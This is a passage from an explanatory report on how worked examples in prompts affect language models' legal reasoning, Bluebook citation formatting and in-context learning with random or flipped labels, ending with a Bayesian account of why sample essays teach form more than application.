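| Llama-2-70B | 74.2% | 65.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 63.1% |
| Average | 75.4% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 79.3% |

An ordinary example lowered the accuracy of all four models, even when it included reasoning written by a legal professional, but the Chain of Logic example raised it in all four. This is good evidence that an example can pass on a way of reasoning and not only a format.

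The size of the benefit is less certain. GPT-3.5 gained almost 11 points, but the other models gained between 0.4 and 2.3. GPT-3.5 improved most on tasks that required arithmetic. One task tested diversity jurisdiction, the rule that a US federal court can hear certain disputes only if no plaintiff comes from the same state as a defendant and more than $75,000 is at stake. On a version that required adding up several claims, Chain of Logic beat the prompt without an example by 36 points.

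Some of the gain probably came from the layout of the question. Servantez and colleagues removed one step at a time and measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on personal jurisdiction, the rule about which state's courts can hear a case against a defendant. Removing the labels for rule, facts and issue lowered accuracy by 25.9 points, about twice as much as removing the split into elements (12.9) or the logical expression (14.8). Removing the questions about each element lowered it by 49.3 points. The exact figures are doubtful, because with 50 test cases every drop should be a multiple of two points, but they suggest that a clearer question format can improve the substance of the answer.

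Translating law into logic can also introduce errors. One task concerned the "J.Crew blocker", a loan clause that restricts a borrower from transferring intellectual property to its subsidiaries. GPT-4 got every case right without an example and 92.6% with Chain of Logic. Under the rule in the prompt, such a clause "typically includes" a ban on some transfers *and* a requirement of consent for others, but Servantez and colleagues join the two with *or* when they describe the task. With Chain of Logic, GPT-4 may have taken the *and* literally and rejected clauses that contained only the ban, which could explain the lower score.

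### Naming the steps without showing them

Telling a model to use IRAC would be easier than writing a worked example. Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, tried this with GPT-3.5 on Japanese bar exam questions from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing. The model reads one or more articles of a statute and decides whether a statement follows from them. For example, one article requires a family court to end an assistance order when certain people request it, so the statement that the court may do so without any request is false.

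The IRAC prompt contained only an instruction to follow the four steps, with no examples. On the 81 questions from 2021, GPT-3.5 got 58 right with a plain prompt and 61 with IRAC. Yu and colleagues tried eight other formulas of this kind. The best, which added an explanation and counterarguments to the usual steps, got 65 right. Luck can help decide which of nine formulas scores highest on so few questions. On the 109 questions from 2022, the same formula scored 71.6%, down from 80.2% in 2021. IRAC scored 70.6% in 2022, below the 75.2% for "Let's think step by step".

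Servantez and colleagues also tested the IRAC instruction, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.2%, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Naming the steps hurt GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same tasks where showing similar steps improved it.

Describing likely mistakes worked slightly better. When Mishra and colleagues added definitions of their error types to a chain-of-thought prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the civil procedure questions rose from 53.7% to 57.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 63.3% to 64.5%. These gains are also small for a test of 175 questions.

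In the COLIEE tests, eight examples gave the steadiest results. GPT-3.5 scored 76.5% on the 2021 questions, only four more correct answers than with the plain prompt, and up to 78.9% on the 2022 questions.

### Whether legal questions vary too much

Mishra and colleagues suggest that legal questions are too diverse for a few examples to help, because the examples stop a model from generalising beyond them. They did not test this hypothesis. If they are right, examples should work better when they closely resemble the question, and an example of a different rule should help little.

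Some of Blair-Stanek and colleagues' results fit this. They generated statutes out of nonsense words, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. One statute defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and defines those two words using others. The question is whether a particular subsection applies to Alexis, who is a "portle". On the simplest statutes, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time without examples. With two worked examples from the same statute, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly, although the examples always concerned a different subsection. On the most complicated statutes, accuracy rose only from 75% to 81%.

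These examples may also have clarified the question. In 9,000 runs without examples, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors, and 2,204 of them were answers that a provision applied when it did not. The right answer was "no" for half of the questions, and GPT-3 got about half of those wrong and almost none of the others. One of the two examples always had the answer "no", with the reason. That example may have shown GPT-3 what "applicable" meant here, without improving its reasoning in general.

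Other results don't fit the explanation based on variety. For the real tax cases, Blair-Stanek and colleagues chose the four most similar examples they had, and accuracy still fell. Wang and colleagues found that 100 sample sentences, which should cover more of the variety, did worse than five. The Chain of Logic example helped even though it came from a different rule, while ordinary examples that also came from a different rule hurt performance in the same experiment. Variety may therefore matter more when an example doesn't show a method that applies to other rules.

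It may also matter whether the example shows how to compare the facts with the text of the rule. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tried ten worked examples on the tax cases, and GPT-3 got 57 out of 100, again below its score without examples. In one of the examples, the answer establishes that Alice is Bob's sister in 2015 and then gives the verdict without stating what the provision says. With these examples in the prompt, GPT-3 had to decide whether Alice came under a paragraph that covers a person's father or mother. It correctly worked out that she was Bob's stepmother but, as in the example, did not compare that fact with the text of the provision. It answered yes, although stepmothers come under the next paragraph.

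The examples for the invented statutes did include the comparison. Each one stated the subsection's terms, checked whether the person met them and then gave the result. This difference might explain why two examples helped so much there, though one wrong answer about a stepmother isn't enough to prove it.

A model can still carry out the step incorrectly after seeing a good example. In one of the invented cases, GPT-3 followed the pattern of its two examples exactly. It named the subsection, quoted a definition, matched the person to the definition and concluded that the subsection applied. But the definition came from a different subsection, so the answer was wrong.

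### Newer models

The results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 studies by Vaddi and by Wang and colleagues mostly used small or older models. Two versions of Qwen3, which dates from 2025, gave opposite results. The score of Qwen3-Thinking, a model built for multi-step reasoning, fell from 56.1% to 49.3% when Wang and colleagues added examples. Qwen3-A3B improved slightly with examples on all three of Vaddi's tests, including from 69.2% to 71.2% on CaseHOLD. The tasks were different, so the results don't show whether examples hurt reasoning models in general.

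Steging et al. compared five additions to a prompt on a legal entailment task, including a worked example, dictionary definitions and IRAC-style instructions. Smaller models did better on average with more additions. The most advanced reasoning model also improved on average with a selection of them. The best selection depended on the model and the subtask. The average gains don't show how much the worked example contributed.

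A current model may already split a rule into elements without an example. Repeating the Chain of Logic experiment on such a model would show whether the method still helps, but the experiment would need harder questions because GPT-4 got 90% right without any example. The LegalBench rules are also simpler than many real ones, and statutes with nested exceptions would leave more room for improvement.

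## Legal citations, where the format is itself a body of rules

Given a few examples, language models wrote Japanese bar exam essays that rarely drew complaints about format, which might suggest that format is the easy part of legal writing. American legal citations are a hard test of that idea because their format follows a long book of rules.

Most US law schools and a majority of federal courts use *The Bluebook* for legal citations. The law reviews of Harvard, Columbia, Yale and the University of Pennsylvania compile it, and its 22nd edition came out in 2025. It has one set of rules for court documents, the Bluepages, and another for law review articles, the Whitepages. The two sets require much the same information about a source but differ in typeface.

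### From a case to its citation

In 2026, legal researchers published a benchmark of 2,058 Bluebook queries. One query asks for a citation to a 2005 United States Supreme Court decision. It gives the full name, "Susette Kelo, et al., Petitioners v. City of New London, et al.", and the location, volume 545, page 469 of United States Reports. The correct answer for a court document is *Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005).

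| In the query | In the citation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Susette Kelo | Kelo | Individuals appear by surname |
| et al., Petitioners | Nothing | Only the first party on each side appears, without its role in the case |
| City of New London | City of New London | "City of" stays when it begins the party's name |
| Volume 545, page 469, of United States Reports | 545 U.S. 469 | The order is volume, abbreviated reporter, first page |
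| United States Supreme Court, 2005 | (2005) | The court drops out when the reporter already identifies it |

*The Indigo Book* (Sprigman and Romig, 2023), a free restatement of the system, sets out the rules behind most of these steps, including the italics for the case name. According to Georgetown Law's *Bluebooking Scholarly Writing* (2026), law review footnotes instead put the case name in ordinary type in a full citation and in italics in the short form. Tarlton Law Library's *Typeface conventions* adds that the name takes italics when it is grammatically part of a sentence in the footnote. The writer therefore has to know what kind of document this is, whether the citation is full or short, and whether the case name is part of a sentence.

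Even a correct sample can mislead a model that copies it too closely. Using the *Kelo* citation as a template for a 1909 Kentucky case, a model might write *Roland v. O'Neal*, 122 S.W. 827 (1909). The South Western Reporter covers several states, so the citation must name the court and should end with "(Ky. 1909)". In an earlier version of the benchmark, a model wrote "(Ky. Ct. App. 1909)" because the Kentucky Court of Appeals had decided the case. But that court was the state's highest until 1976, and the Bluebook cites a state's highest court by the state's abbreviation alone.

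### Scores with and without typeface

Of the 2,058 queries, 914 require a whole citation and the rest require only one part, such as the court and date. The researchers took the answers for court documents from textbook exercises and those for law reviews from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. An output was correct only if it matched the answer exactly, apart from trivial differences in spacing and character encoding. Typeface also had to match, though models could indicate small capitals with tags.

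The main score covers whole citations only and gives more weight to the types that the *Harvard Law Review* cites most often. The table shows this score for six models with no rules in the prompt.

| Model | Exact match | Typeface ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 46% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% | 44% |

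The average is 42.6% when typeface counts and about 61% when it doesn't, so roughly a third of the failures were due to typeface alone. Ignoring typeface also moves Kimi K3 from fourth place to first.

A single repeated mistake can cause many of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol got 76% of basic case citations right for court documents and none for law reviews. On short forms, where both kinds of document use italics, it did slightly better for law reviews. We would expect this pattern from a model that italicizes every case name.

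Other errors concern content. A citation to a statute in an electronic database must state how current the database is, as in "Lexis+ through Ch. 559 of 2024 2d Reg. Sess. of 131st Me. Leg." The models got 7% of these citations right, and ignoring typeface raised that only to 9%. They also did badly on signals, words such as "see" and "cf." that show how strongly a source supports a statement. Choosing a signal takes legal judgment about the source, so it involves substance as well as format.

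Some of the correct answers probably came from memory. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the researchers replaced the page numbers of real cases with random ones, which does not change how the rules apply. Three of the five models, all now outdated, then did worse.

### Whether exact matching is too strict

Exact matching may make the models look worse than they are. Sprigman and Romig quote the Bluebook's 1959 edition, which states that the main purpose of a citation is to help readers find the authority and that the rules "should not be considered invariable". The wrong court in the Kentucky citation would not stop anyone from finding page 827. In the earlier version, the researchers judged that readers could find the source from the vast majority of the models' citations. Citeblog's *Citation Software* points out that courts in the fifty states have quite diverse citation norms,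 so a citation that suits a local court could fail to match the answer key.

The objection is strongest for typeface. For a lawyer preparing a court document, 61% is probably a better guide to the models' usefulness than 42.6%, but it still means that almost four citations in ten need correcting. Even with typeface ignored, the average wrong citation needed 17.4 single-character changes, far more than a missing comma would require.

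That number doesn't show how much harm an error would do. One model in the earlier version described a decision as "rev'd" (reversed) when the correct phrase was "rev'd on other grounds". The omission is only 17 characters long, but it wrongly suggests that a higher court rejected the point for which the writer cites the case. Failing to abbreviate a few words could add as many characters and might do no harm. A better test would report separately whether a citation leads to the source, whether it misstates anything, and whether it follows the Bluebook exactly.

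Law reviews do enforce the exact standard. Five leading ones let the researchers enter an OpenAI reasoning model, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, in the competitions they use to choose student editors. It scored far below the average human candidate, and at one school below everyone who won a place through the competition. The graders at two schools knew which entry was the model's. The exams also included proofreading, which the model did well, so its total score overstated its skill with citations. But it lost some marks by overlooking footnotes or failing to produce italics and small capitals in the exam document, rather than by not knowing the rules.

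### Rules and examples in the prompt

Turning on GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mode raised its exact-match score only a little, from 42.2% to 47.5%. Putting the relevant Bluebook excerpts in the prompt raised the score to 63.1% in standard mode, and reasoning again added a modest amount. The researchers chose the excerpts for each type of citation, so the model did not have to search for the right chapter. Even with the excerpts, it got only 10.5% of citations to electronic statutes right, the same as without them.

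The benchmark does not test example citations in the prompt separately, because the excerpts contained well-formatted examples alongside the rules and no prompt had the examples without the rules. The excerpts raised the score by 29 points for law reviews and 13 for court documents, but the extra benefit for law reviews disappeared when typeface did not count. The researchers attribute this extra benefit largely to the formatted examples, which show the model what the typeface should look like.

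In *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an example separately, using different rules. They gave six models an airline's baggage rules or the NBA's transaction rules, with either no example or one worked problem of the easiest kind. The table shows scores averaged over the six models.

| Task | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees, easiest | 10.8% | 32.0% |
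| Baggage fees, hardest | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| NBA transactions, easiest | 42.5% | 52.3% |
| NBA transactions, hardest | 26.0% | 19.8% |

A passenwho checks a bag that is both too heavy and too large pays the higher of the two surcharges. Models often added them together, charging $230 instead of $200. A worked example can show the whole calculation, which also applies to the next passenger. But a harder NBA problem may require rules that the easy example did not use. On the hardest problems, the example helped most models find more of the relevant rules, yet five of the six models gave fewer correct verdicts. The drop is uncertain because there were only 46 such problems. The models are also old, and newer ones might do much better with or without the example.

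### Format to copy and format to derive

A model can copy some formats from an example because the same features suit every answer. If it has seen one essay in continuous prose, it can write the next one the same way, whatever the question. Other formats, such as legal citations, have to be derived from rules and the facts of each source. A sample citation shows how the rules apply to one case, but the next case may have a different kind of reporter, court or history.

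Whether a model can copy a feature from examples or has to derive it depends on the setting. In a court document, it can copy the italics for case names because every case name has them. In a law review footnote, the italics depend on whether the citation is full or short and on the grammar of the sentence, so the model has to derive them.

Deriving a format is a small exercise in applying rules to facts. The model that cited the wrong Kentucky court used the right kind of abbreviation but missed a fact that determined which one to use, just as the tidy burglary answer quoted the definition of night but failed to account for the time. The results for the Japanese essays therefore support only the claim that examples can fix format that a model can copy. There is much less reason to expect examples to fix format that the model must work out afresh for each source.

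### Leaving the rules to ordinary code

Fixed formatting rules are useful because a programmer can write them down. A Laboratorium blog post (2003) described a Bluebook citation as a skeleton that goes through a single fixed set of transformations. The benchmark's researchers built a program that applies such rules and used language models only to prepare its input.

The model first chooses one of 47 citation types. It then reads the query and fills in a machine-readable (JSON) record with the parties, volume, page, reporter, court and year. Its prompt includes two to nine examples of how to do this. The program then applies the rules for abbreviations, order and typeface. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method worked better than putting the rules in the prompt.

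| Method with GPT-5.6 Sol | Court documents | Law reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 66.3% | 18.1% | 42.2% |
| Rules in the prompt | 79.2% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| Model extracts, program formats | 84.0% | 73.8% | 78.9% |

Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5% with the program, the highest score of the six. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 22.7% to 77.0%, well above the best score any model reached alone. Kimi K3 improved least, to about 53%, partly because the service that hosted it did not check its records for missing or misplaced fields.

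Given correct records, the program got every citation in the benchmark entirely right. The researchers had developed it alongside those queries, so its 98.2% on 228 new ones is more convincing. Nearly all the remaining errors must therefore come from the models choosing the wrong citation type or extracting the details incorrectly. The examples in the extraction prompt may have helped too, since the fields for a case are always the same and a model can copy the pattern. The researchers didn't test the system without these examples, so their share of the gain is unknown.

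The same division of work has succeeded in tax law. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested a system in which the model translates the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a program computes the tax. They used 100 cases and required an answer correct to the dollar. GPT-4.1 got 48 right by calculating the tax directly, and 39 when it had to translate both the statutes and the facts. It got 87 right when people had already translated the statutes and it was given five similar cases as examples.

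DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 correct answers to 40 under the same change, while its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, rose from 22 to 78. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought can hurt performance when the task is to imitate a translation. But another reasoning model, o3, improved from 56 to 81.

Somebody has to encode the rules first. Encoding nine sections of the tax code took manual work, even though earlier researchers had already edited them to remove ambiguities. For citations, much of this work has already been done. Epps's *Bluebook Style* offers a free Bluebook style for the reference manager Zotero, so a writer whose sources are already in Zotero may not need a language model to format them.

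A program can apply a rule such as "night means 21:00 to 06:00", but not one that depends on whether someone acted reasonably, because that gives it nothing to calculate. It also cannot determine whether a case supports the writer's argument. If a model invents a case and fills in every field, the program will produce a correctly formatted citation to it.

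## Examples with random labels, and what models take from examples

None of the legal studies above tested whether corrupting the content of the examples, while keeping their layout, made the answers worse. Researchers have run this experiment many times on short classification tasks, where the content to corrupt is a single word.

### True labels and random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) began the debate with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 examples in a prompt, each a text with its correct label, and then replaced the labels with random ones from the same set. The table shows a small prompt of this kind for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. The last two columns show changes that other researchers made later.

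| Text in the prompt | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| The plot makes no sense. | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The model has to supply the label for the last review. Random labels are sometimes right by luck, as the third one is here.

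Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from one with 774 million weights to GPT-3, with 175 billion, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They count these as 12 models because they used each one with two methods of choosing an answer. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. To save money, they ran the two largest models on only six of the 26 sets.

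Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still mostly did better than with no examples. In a smaller set of tests, they did better even with examples whose labels were always wrong than with no examples, although GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10% on classification.

The researchers then changed other parts of the examples to find out what was helping.

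| Change to the examples | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the texts with unrelated sentences from the news | A loss of 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested |
| Replace the labels with random English words | A loss of 5 to 16 points with the direct method, and 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Leave out the labels, or leave out the texts | Scores close to those without examples, or worse |

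The first two losses are relative to examples with random labels. So the models gained from seeing which labels were allowed, what kind of text to expect, and that a label follows each text. They gained much less from the labels being correct.

The allowed labels and the pairing of text with label are matters of format compliance, but the kind of text concerns the question rather than the answer. The result is therefore a little broader than "models copy the format".

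It is also not direct evidence about essays. Min and colleagues expected text generation to behave similarly but did not test it, because it is hard to make a long answer wrong while keeping everything else about it typical. An example with a wrong label still looks ordinary, but a legal essay with random sentences in it does not.

### What wrong labels cost

Other researchers soon found much larger losses. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, tested the direct method on 17 classification datasets. They measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues had used a score that gives rare labels more weight. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average. At that rate, accuracy would fall by 31 points if every label were wrong, and by about 15 if the labels in a two-way task were chosen at random.

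The rate varied widely between tasks. On one set of hate-speech posts it was 0.815, so getting every label wrong would lower the score by about 80 points. On a few tasks, wrong labels did no harm or even helped slightly. Min and colleagues had also found an outlier, a set of financial news sentences on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

Yoo and colleagues noticed that wrong labels did little harm mainly where the models barely beat guessing even with true labels, and so had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues likewise reported that several of their models, used with the direct method, did no better than guessing on many datasets. Wrong labels therefore probably made little difference in the original experiment partly because some models could not do the task at all.

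Labels also matter more when the examples resemble the question. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels cut accuracy significantly on almost every dataset when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the question. A lawyer who uses the closest precedents as examples should therefore check that they are labeled correctly.

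### Recognising a task and learning one

A model can use examples to identify a task it can already do (task recognition) or to learn a new mapping from questions to answers (task learning). Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* by changing the labels on 16 classification datasets.

With random labels, a model can recognise the task from the texts and the label set, but it can't learn anything from how they are paired. Even the smallest models did better than guessing, and accuracy stayed about the same with larger models or more examples. Pan and colleagues measured task learning by removing the instructions and using arbitrary numbers as labels, so that "positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. Small models did badly. Large models improved with more examples, and with 16 the biggest GPT-3 model was as accurate as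 it was with true labels.

Large models can therefore learn something new from a prompt, but the experiment shows only a limited kind of learning. To label film reviews with numbers, a model has to work out that 1 stands for favourable, but it already knows from training what makes a review favourable. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their task learning may be an advanced kind of task recognition. They also found that it improved more slowly on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is closer to applying a legal rule than judging sentiment is.

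Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to go against what the words mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) scored answers against the true labels. A model that follows flipped examples should therefore score below 50% on a task with two labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every example had the wrong label. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing.

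Training a model to follow instructions made it more resistant to flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but none of its instruction-trained versions did worse than guessing. The same training made PaLM better at using unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction training thus seems to help a model learn new labels while making it less likely to drop the usual meanings of familiar ones. This resistance isn't universal, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained this way and still followed flipped labels.

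Size is not the whole explanation either. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights could learn flipped labels on some tasks, but Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concluded that models of 1 to 12 billion weights cannot. Given eight examples with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.4% on film reviews, down from 92.5% with correct labels. That score is close to chance, which means the model neither ignored the flipped labels nor adopted them.

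### How much of the gain is format

Examples in a prompt can raise accuracy by making more answers readable or by making more of them right. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the two effects separately in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* by comparing the answers to each question with and without examples in the prompt.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without examples. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 answers are unusable because the label isn't on the list or is in a form the marking program can't read. With examples, all 20 unusable answers become usable, and 14 of them are right. Among the other 80, six change from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. Better formatting accounts for 14 of the 15 points, and better judgement for one.

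Long and colleagues tested four models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on nine classification datasets with five randomly chosen examples. The examples helped mostly by getting the models to give usable labels. Their effect on judgement was unstable, and on every dataset they made at least one model's judgement worse. Listing the allowed labels in the instructions worked about as well as giving examples, except for Llama 2. When the prompt already had that list, examples added little.

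Wrong labels in the examples made the models' judgement worse but hardly affected how many answers were usable. This would explain why Min and colleagues saw such small losses, because most of the benefit came from format, which wrong labels left intact.

Long and colleagues also found an exception. Examples similar to the question improved judgement considerably, because they tended to have the same correct label as the question and the models tended to repeat it. When the researchers picked similar examples with a different label, the models did worse than with random examples. Using examples this way resembles arguing from the nearest precedent, and both fail when two cases look alike but differ in the fact that matters.

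The same study is one of the few to test longer answers. The researchers asked models to write stories and summaries, and scored them by how many words they shared with a human-written version. On summaries of chat conversations, ChatGPT scored 25.5 without examples and 28.8 with five. When the researchers reworded the sample summaries in a formal style, keeping their meaning, the score fell to 26.7, erasing more than 60% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore probably came from matching the style of the human summaries. But a score based on shared words inevitably depends on style, and would not detect an improvement in what the summaries covered.

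### Hundreds of examples

Current models can take far more than 16 examples in a prompt. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that using hundreds or thousands of examples could bring substantial gains over using a few.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested a long-context version of Llama 2 on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels, such as the reasons a customer might contact a bank. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. The researchers restricted the model to valid labels throughout, so the gain could not have come from more usable answers. This is strong evidence that examples can improve substantive accuracy, at least when there are enough of them.

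The improvement seems to come from looking up similar examples rather than working out a general rule. Bertsch and colleagues processed the examples in separate blocks, so the model could not compare most of them with each other but could still use all of them when answering the question. Accuracy hardly changed. The benefit of choosing similar examples over random ones also shrank as the prompt grew, from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500 on the banking questions, presumably because a large random set already contains some close matches.

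Stronger models gained less from additional examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples without restricting their answers. Accuracy levelled off early. After that, the models kept producing fewer invalid labels, so the later examples improved only the format.

More examples can also worsen performance. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on a set of science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, even in larger models.

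Bar exam essays would differ from all these datasets. With 1,000 customer messages and 77 labels, each label has about 13 examples. But even 1,000 essays might include only a handful on the point of fraud law that the next question raises, so a model that looks up close matches would find few.

### Newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six recent small models, with up to 8 billion weights, and confirmed the original finding that random labels do little harm. But when all eight examples had the same label and the right answer was a different one, no model scored above 12%. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with a balanced set of labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were misleading, and 0% when all eight were.

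Liu also labeled the examples with a mixture of nonsense words, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". They apparently treated the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers. Measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B support this. Partway through its computation, the correct answer was almost always ahead, even after misleading examples, but later stages replaced it with the label from the examples.

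These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In one instruction-trained model, using the chat format it was designed for reduced the loss to 18 points.

Correct examples can mislead too. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary film reviews with reworded ones such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", and labelled them correctly as negative. With 32 such examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Accuracy fell much less when neutral facts replaced the reviews, so the model had probably learned to reverse the apparent sentiment rather than simply lost track of the task. The largest models from two newer families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, were almost unaffected.

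The same study also tested reasoning. The models had to solve multi-step logic problems, given either no examples or eight with worked solutions. The table shows the results for the hardest level.

| Model | No examples | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% |
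| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% |

The two older models gained about 16 points. Of the four newer ones, two gained and two lost slightly. The newer models started with higher scores and so had less room to improve, and the scores don't show how much of any gain came from readable answers. Still, the pattern agrees with *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), which found that in mathematics, worked examples mainly align the output format of strong models.

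None of these newer tests used a leading commercial model. On the evidence so far, the claim that correct labels barely matter holds only for some tasks, mostly with small models and randomly chosen examples. The finding that models take the permitted answers and the layout from examples has held up much better. The biggest change is that examples have become less necessary, since the strongest recent models already do well without them.

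### The Bayesian account

Many of these results fit a theory that Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), before the experiments with random labels. According to the theory, a model learns during training what usually follows in many kinds of documents. When it later reads a prompt, it infers what kind of document the prompt is, using the examples as evidence. The examples thus shift probability among tasks that the model already knows.

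A simple version of the theory has two formulas:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) × p(h | D)

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h)

Here D is the set of examples, x is the new question, y is a possible answer, and h is a candidate task. In the first formula, the model multiplies the probability of the answer under each task by the probability of that task given the examples, then adds up the results. The second formula is Bayes' theorem. A task is more probable given the examples if it was probable beforehand, p(h), and if it would often produce examples like these, p(D | h). The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

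Suppose a model sees film reviews, each followed by a word, and knows two tasks that could explain the words, naming the sentiment and naming the genre. Before seeing any examples, the model gives sentiment a probability of 20% and genre 80%. If the task is sentiment, the right label ("positive" or "negative") appears with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.3, because people make mistakes and the model isn't sure of its own judgement. If the task is genre, each of these two labels appears with probability 0.01.

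A correct label is 60 times as likely if the task is sentiment as if it is genre, so it multiplies the odds of sentiment by 60, while a wrong label multiplies them by 30.

| Labels in the examples | Odds of sentiment against genre | Probability of sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One, right | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| One, wrong | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| Three, all right | 54,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |
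| Three, one right and two wrong | 13,500 to 1 | over 99.9% |

With three examples, true and random labels have practically the same effect. When the model is given the review "The plot makes no sense" without examples, the probability that it writes "negative" is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 13%. After three examples of either kind, it is about 60%. The answers are much better, but the model's judgement of the review has not changed, because under the sentiment task "negative" is still twice as probable as "positive".

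Explaining flipped labels requires a third candidate task, naming the opposite of the sentiment. Suppose the model initially treats this task as a thousand times less probable than ordinary sentiment. Each flipped label is twice as probable under the opposite task, so it doubles that task's odds. The odds are still 8 to 1,000 after three examples, about even after ten, and about 65 to 1 in favour of the opposite task after sixteen. A model that gave the opposite task a lower starting probability would need more examples, which might be why instruction-trained models are less likely to follow flipped labels.

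Xie and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small artificial language. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved under certain assumptions that a model learning from a prompt is identifying a task more than learning it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the theory to practical, large-scale settings.

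Liu regards the nonsense labels as evidence against the Bayesian account. He argues that a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and go back to what it knows about dogs and cats. This objection seems too strong. A task whose answers are "dog" and "cat" would hardly ever produce "foo", "vex" and "orb", so a Bayesian learner should conclude that the task is something else, even if it can't tell what. The account's bigger weakness is that its supporters can explain almost any result by adding another candidate task. It is most useful for stating what examples can and cannot do.

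### Why sample essays may show form better than application

The theory suggests a reason why sample essays might improve the form of a legal answer more than its application of law to facts. The argument has five steps:

1. Good sample essays share their form, but each applies its own rules to its own facts.
2. More than one way of applying a rule will fit the same few essays.
3. Two ways that agree on the sample essays can disagree about a new case.
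4. The essays then do not determine which way the model uses, so its training and the rest of the prompt must determine it.
5. If a model applies law badly without examples, a few essays will therefore improve its form more than its application.

A prompt about the statute that punishes entering a dwelling at night might contain two sample answers. In one, the accused enters at 23:00, when it is dark, and is guilty. In the other, the accused enters at noon, when it is light, and is not guilty. Both answers have the same four headings, so the form is clear. But judging by the clock and judging by darkness both give the right result in these two cases. The two tests give different results only in a case such as an entry at 20:40 in the dark.

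In Bayesian terms, these verdicts are equally probable under both ways of judging, so the examples can't change the odds between the two ways. If training has left the model three times as likely to judge by darkness as by the other way, a hundred examples of the same kind won't change that ratio, even though two were enough to show it the headings.

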